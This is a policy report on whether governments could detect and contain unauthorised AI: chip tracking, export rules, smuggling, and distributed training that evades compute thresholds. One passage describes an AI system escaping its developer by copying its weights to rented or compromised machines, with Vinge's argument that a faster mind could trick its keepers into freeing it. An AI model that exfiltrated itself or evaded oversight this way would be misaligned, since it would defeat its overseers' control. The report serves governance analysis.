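# Could a police force or government agency track and contain AI systems built by hackers and scientists?

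## What would an AI police have to find, and where could it step in?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software, and most software is easy to copy and hard to track. A government that wants to control dangerous AI therefore needs to know whether its police or another agency could find and stop systems that people build or run without permission. These systems range from a secret project with thousands of specialised chips to a program that one person downloads and alters at home, and such downloads are already routine. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) puts the number of text-generating AI programs on Hugging Face, the central website where developers publish them, at more than 200,000.

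The best-known AI police are fictional. In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), an international agency called the Turing Registry monitors every AI and destroys any that tries to grow smarter. One character says, "Every AI ever built has an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead." Brians (2016), in *William Gibson*, a university study guide, describes the Registry's officers as police who prevent computers from "reaching improper levels of intelligence and power".

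The agents in the novel do fairly ordinary detective work. The fan-written William Gibson Wiki summarizes their case. The agency takes notice when the owner of an illegal clinic in Japan performs a groundbreaking operation, applies for seven basic patents and turns out to control three medical research consortiums. From the clinic, the agents follow a hacker named Case and his companions from city to city, lose them, find them again, and ask a media company to check its inventory for a stolen recording. They finally arrest Case for "conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence". All of these leads involve people, money or property. Wintermute, the AI behind the plot, has an owner too. The University of Virginia's *Like, I own your brain and what you know* reproduces a passage in which Wintermute holds Swiss citizenship while a company owns its basic software and mainframe. The agency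 still fails to stop Wintermute, which by the end of the book has merged with a second AI and spread through the whole network.

The science-fiction writer Rudy Rucker, a friend of Gibson's, reread the novel in 2023 and found the shotgun image "hopelessly outdated", because today's AIs run on many machines at once and have no single location. ITPro's *Why Neuromancer's warnings could shape tomorrow's laws* makes the same objection and adds that lightweight versions already run on phones and laptops. Rucker also wrote that a company can fire the scientist who unshackles its AI, but the scientist will have a job somewhere else the next day.

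The classic statement of that second doubt is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge about the moment when machines more intelligent than humans begin to drive progress. Vinge thought that work towards such machines would continue even if every government understood the threat and was deadly afraid of it. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

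Vinge offers this as a claim about incentives and does not examine any actual ban. It is most convincing for rival states, which cannot police each other. The claim is weaker for a group inside a state's own territory, which may want a powerful AI as much as anyone but lack the means to build one. Vinge was also asking whether progress as a whole would stop. By that standard, a ban that held one group back for five years would fail, but a government might be content with it. How many people could be the "someone else" depends on what it takes to make or run a powerful AI.

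### Models, weights and the ways to run them

The core of a modern AI system is a model, a program produced by a long computation called training rather than written line by line by a programmer. Training starts with a network of adjustable numbers, feeds it enormous amounts of text or other data, and shifts the numbers slightly after each batch to improve the output. The final numbers are the model's weights. They are a file, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, George Balston's September 2026 analysis for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes weights as very expensive to produce but trivial to copy. Much of the expense is for computing power, or compute, which engineers measure in chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP). Lawmakers can use the same measure to set a compute threshold, an amount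 of compute above which a law or treaty imposes duties.

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, so other people can only use it as a service. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models closed. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. Many people call such models "open source", but Özcan and colleagues avoid the term because many releases leave out the training data or the full code. Without these, outsiders can run and alter the model but can't rebuild it from scratch.

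Rucker's objection to the shotgun fits open-weight models much better than closed ones. A closed model has a known location, or at least a company that can shut it off. In June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to its model Fable 5. In *Turing Police*, Pesce (2026) took that order, together with proposals at the G7 summit the same month, as a sign that a real Turing Registry was emerging. Such an order could not work on an open-weight model, because nobody can recall copies that other people have already saved.

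An open-weight model can be run by a hosting provider, which uses its own or rented chips and sells access, or self-hosted, which means the user runs it on hardware they own or rent. Self-hosting the most capable open-weight models is expensive. RUSI estimated that a leading one from July 2026 needs eight high-end Nvidia chips or their equivalent, which cost £220,000 to £260,000 to buy or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent. That would deter most individuals but hardly trouble an established fraud ring, and smaller models need far less hardware.

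Whoever holds the weights can also change them. One way is fine-tuning, which is additional training that changes how an existing model behaves and costs much less than the original training. A hospital might use it to adapt a model to medical records. Someone else might use it to remove the training and filters, known as safeguards, that developers add to try to make a model refuse harmful requests. According to Özcan and colleagues, users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model, and standard tests often miss the damage.

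The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it use more compute while it produces an answer. The software around the model also matters, such as the tools that an AI agent uses to carry out tasks over many steps. Pesce suspects that Gemma 4, a small open model from Google, could come close to a much more powerful one if someone built the right software around it. His evidence is thin, consisting of a guess about Gemma and one company's announcement that Fable 5 combined with a second model had outscored Fable 5 alone. But his view is consistent with the report's finding, and if both are right, an authority that measures only the initial training will underestimate some finished systems.

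### Five points at which an authority could act

Training a leading model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which somebody has to make, sell, ship and house. This is the earliest point where an authority could step in, by recording who holds the chips or barring certain buyers.

The next stage is training, when an authority could require notice of any run above a compute threshold, inspect the data centre, or order the run to stop. The largest runs are hard to overlook because they use so much equipment and electricity, but fine-tuning is much easier to miss.

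After training, the developer decides whether to release the weights. A government could require safety tests before release or ban release altogether. This is its last chance to deal with a single, identifiable holder of the weights.

After a model is released, an agency could turn to the companies that host it. People without enough hardware of their own have to rent it or buy access from a provider, which has customer accounts, payment records and the ability to cut someone off. A know-your-customer rule would require providers to establish who a customer is before serving them. Hosting could also be the target of a takedown, a police or court-ordered operation that seizes or disables servers, domains or software. Hosting providers often rent their chips from another company, as RUSI notes, so one user may leave traces at two firms.

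The remaining point where police could step in is when someone uses an AI system to commit a crime. They start from a fraud, a break-in or a victim and work back towards a suspect, much as they would with any other crime. They may never learn which model the suspect ran, and they may not need to know to get a conviction.

### Who would have to pass through them

The "hackers and scientists" people worry about are a mixed group, and some never pass through the earlier points. The table shows where each kind of target would have to become visible.

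| Target | Chips | Training | Release of the weights | Hosting | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | Yes, in great numbers | Yes | Only if it publishes | Yes, on its own or rented servers | Yes, mostly by its customers |
| Funded group that hides | Yes | Yes | No | Only if it rents | Yes |
| Small team that adapts a public model | A few, often rented | Fine-tuning only | Only if it republishes its version | Optional | Yes |
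| Criminal user | Only when self-hosting | No | No | Yes, unless self-hosting | Yes |
| System acting against its developer's wishes | Uses chips that others own | Already complete | Only if it copies its weights out | Yes, it needs machines to run on | Yes |

A large laboratory could break the law, but it would struggle to hide because it has an office, employees who might talk, and suppliers who know what it bought. A group with money and a reason for secrecy needs much the same materials, so an authority has the best chance of catching it early, while it is acquiring chips or running them. If the group finishes training unnoticed, doesn't share the weights, and keeps them on its own hardware, an authority has little to look for until the group does something with the model.

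The small team is a harder case, because another laboratory has already completed the expensive stages of building the model. The team needs only a modest amount of fine-tuning, which from the outside looks like the everyday work of companies and universities. If it only adds software around the model, there is no training to detect. Chip controls and compute thresholds could have affected the original developer, but they have very little effect on people who download the finished model.

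Criminals do not have to build their own AI systems. RUSI reports that most documented criminal activity so far has involved closed models. It gives the example of a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud and to impersonate law enforcement, until OpenAI disrupted the network in July 2026. In cases like this, the company that hosts the model can intervene. But criminals may well use open-weight models more than the published cases suggest, because companies such as OpenAI report what they find on their own services, and no company can monitor a model running on a criminal's own hardware in the same way.

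The remaining target is the AI system itself. An agent that acts against its developer's wishes still needs machines to run on, and the developer can switch it off as long as it runs on the developer's own. If the agent copied its weights elsewhere, it would have to rent or break into other machines, and either could leave evidence at a hosting company.

Vinge did not expect the developer's control to last. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over some years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. He also expected rules built into the machine to fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than unrestricted versions, and human competition would favour those. The prison argument depends on the mind being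 far quicker than its keepers, so we can learn little from it about a weaker agent, whose escape would depend on ordinary faults in its developer's security. The argument about rules rests on competition between the people who build the machines, so it does not require such a fast mind.

### Tracking, containing, deterring and punishing

Whether an AI police would be useful also depends on its job. Tracking means knowing who has which chips or models and what they do with them, as when Gibson's agents follow up the clinic owner's patents. Containing means keeping a system from spreading or operating, as with the suspension of Fable 5. Deterring means giving people a reason not to try. Meta tried this with licence terms that prohibit military use of its open-weight models, apparently without much success, since Özcan and colleagues mention allegations of Chinese military use. Punishing means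 imposing a penalty afterwards, such as a prison sentence for someone who runs a scam network.

An authority can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Case's arrest does nothing to stop Wintermute. Similarly, a police force could convict every person who commits fraud with an open-weight model without removing a single copy of it, though the convictions might still deter others. Vinge's argument is about containment. Even if he is right that somebody will build the forbidden machine, a state may be able to identify the builders and prosecute them if they are within its reach. The threat of prison can't deter an agent that has left its developer's control, so deterrence and punishment could work only on the people who built it or let it loose.

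## Can a state detect the training of a powerful model?

To stop a dangerous model before it exists, an authority has to detect the training in progress or, preferably, the preparations for it. Training takes data, algorithms and compute. Governments and researchers have concentrated on compute because it comes from physical machines, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and leave few traces.

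*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) sets out the standard case for this approach, known as compute governance. Large-scale training can be detected because of the equipment and electricity it needs. A government can also keep chips from a particular buyer, which is much harder with an algorithm or a finished model. Computing power is easy to measure and report. Finally, very few firms can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits.

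A year earlier, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips save occasional snapshots of the weights they are training, so that inspectors could later check what a developer had trained. No such system is in use, so for now an authority has to rely on what it can see from outside the chip.

### The footprint of a large run

A developer would need roughly 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 90 days, assuming the chips average 40% of their full speed. Chips in a real run fall short of full speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data. An H100 at full speed performs about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, so at 40% it performs about 4 × 10^14. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, each chip would complete about 3.1 × 10^21 of the 10^26 operations.

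A standard server holds eight of them, so the developer needs 4,000 servers. Each server draws a little over 10 kilowatts (kW), or about 41 megawatts (MW) in total for all of them. Efficient cooling and other equipment bring this to roughly 45 MW, about as much as 37,000 American homes use on average. At a less efficient site, where each server accounts for 15 kW, the total would be 60 MW.

The hardware is also expensive. An installed H100 costs about $50,000 at the prices used in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), so the whole cluster would cost $1.6 billion. The table compares this run with one a tenth as large and with a single server.

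| | 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | One eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 32,000 | 3,200 | 8 |
| Power | About 45 MW | About 4.5 MW | 10 to 15 kW |
| Hardware cost | $1.6 billion | $160 million | $400,000 |
| Satellite images | Large building, cooling plant, electrical substation, heat | A commercial building with heavy cooling | Nothing |
| Power-grid data | A new connection on an industrial scale | A load like that of a factory | About as much as two home car chargers |
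| Purchase records | An order that few companies could place | A large order, possibly split among resellers | One order among many thousands |

Rahman argues that nobody can hide a data centre big enough for a leading model, because satellite images and monitoring of the power grid would reveal it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control chips, adds that infrared imaging can detect the heat of an undeclared site. Construction also takes time, so an authority might have months of warning before the first chip is switched on.

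But satellites and electricity meters can only show that a data centre exists. According to Ansari, observers can't tell AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling by power use alone, and no published study has measured how often such monitoring would raise false alarms. A developer could also rent a third of a site with 100,000 chips without changing anything visible from outside. The authority would then need the site's records or an employee willing to talk.

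Smaller runs are harder to spot. Ansari cites about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022. That is an average of 150 kW, which is about a three-hundredth of the demand in the example and less than many office buildings use. A single eight-chip server is nearly impossible to detect, but it would need nearly a thousand years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A developer might try to train faster and still avoid detection by linking many small sites over the internet, a method called distributed training.

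### What developers have to report

Lawmakers have so far relied mainly on developers to identify themselves. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish safety information and report incidents, and prohibits them from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

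Executive Order 14110 imposed a similar federal rule in the US from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also required reports of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. That is about 100,000 chips at the H100 speed used above, so a developer with the 32,000-chip cluster would have had to report the training run but not the cluster.

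Ansari points out that none of these governments set up an independent technical way to check the figures or find undeclared training runs. The thresholds work for companies that intend to obey the law, which probably includes most of those able to spend $1.6 billion on chips. Someone training a model in secret would not report it. The law would then only give prosecutors a charge to bring if they found the run some other way, and even that may not deter a wealthy developer. SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million, less than 0.1 per cent of the cost of the hardware in the example.

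### Keeping track of the chips

A state could find undeclared training runs by using a registry that records the owner and location of every advanced chip, much as governments register aircraft. Such registries are still proposals, but some governments have begun to collect some of this information. Under a US rule from November 2026, American-owned companies that receive advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil can avoid a licence requirement but must file monthly reports, as the law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

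A registry goes out of date when someone moves a chip without reporting it. Location verification is meant to catch this. A computer in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Measurements from several cities narrow down the area. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, since otherwise a different machine at the approved address could answer for it.

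The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to find a building or to tell Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait.

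Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that works partly in this way. It combines server data with communication delay to judge whether a chip is where it should be, as EconoTimes reports in *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, but gave no start date. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, or about three clusters of the size in the example.

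It also depends on the owner's cooperation. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the customer installs a program on each server that sends readings to an Nvidia service. The two newest generations of chips can also prove cryptographically that they are genuine, but the 32,000 chips in the example are H100s, which are one generation too old to do this.

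#### The Chip Security Act

In the United States, Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December the congressional leaders concerned had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. The Act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

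The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Still, Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence suggests that it considers at least basic tracking practical.

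The Chip Security Act may require less than its supporters suggest. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including signal-based location checks and periodic inspections of the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move the evidence. The objection is sound, but the department could meet it by writing stricter rules. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026) notes that the same version does not require manufacturers to add location tracking or a remote off switch.

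The act also has a domestic gap. It applies only to chips that are exported or moved within or between foreign countries, so it would not cover a group that buys its chips in Texas and trains its model there. This gap matters more for tracking AI systems built by hackers and scientists than for trade with China.

#### Chips already in use

The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the act becomes law to impose the requirement. Chips delivered before then could remain untracked. The government could order their owners to install tracking software, but it would first have to know who they are, and those with something to hide could ignore the order or keep the machines offline.

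Better hardware would not solve this quickly. The H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs. Ansari considers these weak evidence against a dishonest owner, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and the owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. A tamper-resistant meter would need new chips. Ansari cites an estimate that the meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years to get enough of the new chips into use. Until then, a secretive developer would have good reason to buy older chips without the meter.

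### Checking who rents them

Cloud companies that rent out chips already have billing records showing how many chips a customer used, for how long and how they were connected. Software can also estimate what the chips are doing. Ansari describes classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but this was under cooperative conditions, and researchers have not systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. Each company's records also cover only its own chips, so a customer could make a job harder to detect by splitting it among several companies.

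Know-your-customer checks would add the customer's name to these records. The United States now has a limited version, in the November 2026 rule that created the monthly reports. The rule requires a licence to supply chips when the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to a company that is based in China or another listed country, or whose ultimate owner is. Chinese companies that could not legally buy the most advanced chips had been renting them in South-East Asia, a practice that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces to the early 2020s.

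The limit is about 750 H100s, or 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score that US export rules use to compare chips. It counts linked data centres together, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads. A customer therefore can't stay under the limit just by using several of one operator's buildings. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

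Under the same assumptions, a customer who rented 750 H100s continuously would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only about 13 months to reach the EU's 10^25. The limit is therefore low enough to catch the largest runs easily, but a patient customer could still train a substantial model while staying under it.

Unlike the Chip Security Act, the rule can apply to chips already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the owner of a foreign data centre must seek permission if it starts using covered chips for a restricted customer. But the duty depends on where the customer is based, not on what it trains, so a British start-up could rent the same 750 chips without triggering it. A criminal group behind an American company whose real owners no one has checked could do the same.

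The rule may also face a challenge in court. The Commerce Department had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the department had asked Congress for a new law on the subject, apparently because it thought it needed one.

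### The record on smuggled chips

Chip smuggling is the best available test of how well a government tracks this hardware. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has strong reasons to enforce the restrictions, but very large shipments seem to have got through.

In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, Asianet Newsable reports in *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. One of the accused was a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro. An indictment from November 2025 alleges that smugglers sent chips through Thailand and Malaysia. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the office of Senator Mike Rounds says reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions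 of more than $100 million each.

At the earlier example's price of $50,000 per installed chip, $100 million buys about 2,000 H100s, and $1.6 billion buys a cluster that can pass California's threshold in 90 days. The March charges are unproven, but if they are true, a single conspiracy moved enough hardware for a training run of that size. Smugglers may charge far more than the normal price, however, so the number of chips could be smaller. We also can't tell from these cases what share of the trade investigators have found.

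The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, shows how slow enforcement can be even with a known suspect. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* account of the case. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling, and the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. The department says it followed proper procedure. Between the handover and the listing, someone with enough chips could have completed three 90-day training runs.

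Congress has considered paying whistleblowers to come forward sooner. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would give them 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information and require an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The House must still pass it, and it is not among the three chip bills that Eastland lists as part of the defence package. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The idea has promise because a large shipment involves brokers, drivers and technicians, and a share of a large fine could tempt any of them to report it.

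The United States has a poor record of tracking smuggled chips. It has done somewhat better at punishing smugglers, since prosecutors have traced some large schemes afterwards. A small group without a government behind it would probably find smuggling on this scale much harder than the networks that supply China do. But a group inside the United States might not need to smuggle chips, because it could buy them legally.

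### When the same ability needs less compute

Even perfect tracking of large clusters would lose some of its value if dangerous models no longer needed them. Developers keep finding better training methods, so the compute needed for a given ability falls over time. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, did at least as well on standard tests as the original GPT-4 from March 2023. Rahman lists its training compute as 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, against an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. That is about a sixth as much after 21 months, as if the compute needed had halved every eight months. This puts DeepSeek-V3 below the EU's threshold, which GPT-4 exceeds.

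This is only one pair of models, and the figure for GPT-4 is an outside estimate, so this section assumes a slower rate, with the compute needed halving every year. At that rate, an ability that takes 32,000 H100s today would take 1,000 after five years, drawing about 1.4 MW. After ten years it would take 31, which fit in four servers. Faster chips would reduce these numbers further.

Defenders of compute governance reply that the developers with the most chips can use the better methods too, and that if they do, the largest runs will still produce the most capable models. Rahman's figures are consistent with this, since GPT-5, released in August 2025, used an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times as much as GPT-4. That increase took 29 months, which is much slower than the doubling roughly every six months that Ansari gives as the longer trend for leading models. One possible reason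 is that developers have shifted towards improving models after the initial training, which may also make the largest initial run a less reliable sign of the most capable model.

The reply works well if the aim is to watch for abilities that no model has had before. It works less well for a particular dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because that ability remains dangerous after better models appear. In that case, detecting large training runs gives a government some years to prepare before smaller groups catch up. How many years depends on how fast methods improve and how much the leading developers publish about them.

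It also means that one threshold can't serve both purposes for long. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which makes sense for a regulator focusing on the leading developers as their training runs grow. An authority that wanted to keep one dangerous ability out of private hands would have to lower its threshold every year. If the compute needed for that ability halved annually, within a decade the authority would be looking for clusters of four servers, which many universities and ordinary companies already own.

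## Can training be spread out so that nobody notices?

A data centre with 32,000 chips is hard to hide, but the chips do not all have to be in one building. Satellites and electricity meters would reveal very little if a developer could divide the chips among hundreds of small sites. Until recently, slow connections between sites ruled this out. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that in conventional training, chips send each other updates several times a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that over ordinary home connections, one exchange of updates for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days. Training needs some 235,000 exchanges, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

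### How separate sites train one model

Researchers got round this problem by letting each site work alone for longer. In a method called DiLoCo, published in 2023, every site starts with an identical copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data for up to several hundred steps. It then sends the other sites the difference between its trained copy and the starting version. The sites average these differences, apply the result to the starting version, and begin the next round from the same updated copy. Exchanging differences every 500 steps requires only a 500th of the communication needed to exchange them after every step. Compressing the differences reduces it further.

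The method wastes some computing power because the copies diverge while they train separately, and averaging them loses part of what each has learned. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. A simple extrapolation suggests that training across 10,000 sites would take six times the compute of a conventional run to produce an equally good model.

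In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish between one organisation linking its own distant sites and a community pooling its hardware without a central coordinator. They call the second decentralised training, and it worries them more because a government may find no company it can order to stop.

### What developers have achieved in the open

The largest community training run so far produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 70 participants contributed in total, with at most 20 in any one round. Each participant was expected to have at least one server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. The sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, so the chips were busy almost 95% of the time. Because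 anyone could join, the organisers could not trust the contributions. They used software to test whether a contribution improved the model, and rewarded useful work through a cryptocurrency network called Bittensor.

Covenant-72B roughly matches Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%, Covenant-72B scored 67.1% and Llama-2-70B scored 65.6%. INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet, scored 32.7%. Covenant-72B did worse than Llama-2-70B on some other tests, but it trained on little more than half as much text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, since the two models also differ in their data and training recipes.

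By 2026, matching Llama-2-70B was no longer impressive in itself. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, points out that Covenant-72B used perhaps 160 chips at a time, while leading models use tens or hundreds of thousands. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Grok 4, a leading model from 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10^26, about a thousand times as much. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the training compute set as the EU's legal threshold and less than a two-hundredth of California's.

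Two projects from mid-2026 took a different approach, giving each machine a piece of the model instead of a full copy. This lets people take part with much cheaper hardware. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a run with 100 billion parameters on 48 older chips in five American data centres. The developers stopped it after about two days because of the cost. Although the model is larger than Covenant-72B, it had processed about a thousandth as much text and used roughly a 700th of the compute. Cruz presents it as a test of the system rather than a finished model. *Agora* (2026) reports on Pluralis-8B, which has only 8 billion parameters but completed a full run on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words), using about a twentieth of Covenant-72B's compute. In another open run, Pluralis used more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards to train a model of similar size.

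Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that the largest internet-based runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against a recent rate of about fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, the internet-based runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because the organisers would have to gather far more hardware than they have now. It compares them with two existing networks:

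- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, had enough computing power at its peak to perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly what GPT-4 needed.
- Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that the networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but that their training runs will not reach the scale of the leading ones this decade. Neither comparison is close. Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation is a very different workload from AI training, and Bitcoin's specialised machines can't train a model. The two runs from mid-2026 used less compute than Covenant-72B, so growth may already have slowed.

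Still, distributed training could matter even if it doesn't match the most advanced models. DeepSeek-V3, which roughly matches the original GPT-4, took only about seven times as much compute to train as Covenant-72B. One more year of 20-fold growth would take community projects past that amount, although they would lose some of the benefit because merging copies of a model is inefficient.

### Harder to find and harder to switch off

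Kryś and colleagues expect distributed training to make runs harder to detect, partly because it makes splitting a job among several cloud companies easier. They call this compute structuring, after splitting a bank deposit to avoid a reporting rule. The companies might recognise the pattern if they combined their records, but Kryś and colleagues found that work on customer checks and monitoring was advancing too slowly to address the risk.

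A training run would be difficult to contain even after an authority had found it. A conventional run stops when its data centre loses power, but *Agora* reports that the Pluralis-8B run recovered without intervention after many contributors left at once. A police raid on a few sites might have no more effect than those departures did. Removing most of the sites at once would probably do real damage, however. In small simulations, *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) found that quality fell sharply once fewer than about 60% of the updates arrived in time. The exact figure may not carry over to Pluralis-8B, which used a different system.

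An agency might also find a network's central points of control easier to target than its sites. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that every training network so far had at least one, and Covenant-72B had several. Its participants exchanged their results through storage accounts at one company, Cloudflare, and depended on Bittensor for their rewards. Covenant AI, the company behind the model, later left Bittensor in a dispute over who controlled it. Its founder, Sam Dare, said that the promise that no single entity was in charge "is a lie", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*. He also accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of cutting off the payments to Covenant's part of the network, Unchained reports. If the accusation is true, a court could have stopped those payments by ordering Steeves to cut them off.

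Such an order might not end the activity. The part of Bittensor that Covenant used now appears to host another project, which has produced a smaller model, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. The order would not destroy the unfinished model either, because every site in the Covenant run had a full copy. Any site could have kept the latest version and continued training alone, though much more slowly.

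### What evasion would cost

Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for strict international limits on AI, estimates that a developer could evade compute thresholds by distributing training. Rahman puts the cost at anywhere from millions of dollars for the lowest proposed threshold to billions for the highest one in force. These estimates come from a simulation and go far beyond anything developers have tested. California's threshold is about 200 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, the largest run available for comparison. Rahman based the main efficiency figures on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, then applied them to up to 250 times that number.

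Rahman thinks the general conclusion is sound but the exact figures are very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. Some assumptions are pessimistic about how well the methods work at scale. Others favour the evader, who is assumed to have tens of trillions of words of good text, more than anyone has collected from the open web.

A scattered training run can also cross a compute threshold without producing a model as good as the threshold implies. In Rahman's simulation, a scattered run of 10^26 FLOP produced a model about as good as one trained conventionally with a fifth of that. A regulator concerned about dangerous abilities would therefore have somewhat less to fear than the cost estimate suggests.

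### Finding the people and the money

Rahman also rated ways an authority might detect such a run. The ratings are judgements about how well each measure would work if a government adopted it. No one is publicly known to have tried these measures on a secret distributed run.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
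| Whistleblower rewards | High | Low | Very low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |

Watching internet traffic for signs of training, the obvious technical measure, is the least effective. Most traffic is encrypted, so an observer can see how much data moves and where it goes, but not what it contains. The amount may look no different from ordinary household use. Slowing everyone's connection would hinder a distributed training run more, but Rahman rejects this because it would punish the whole population.

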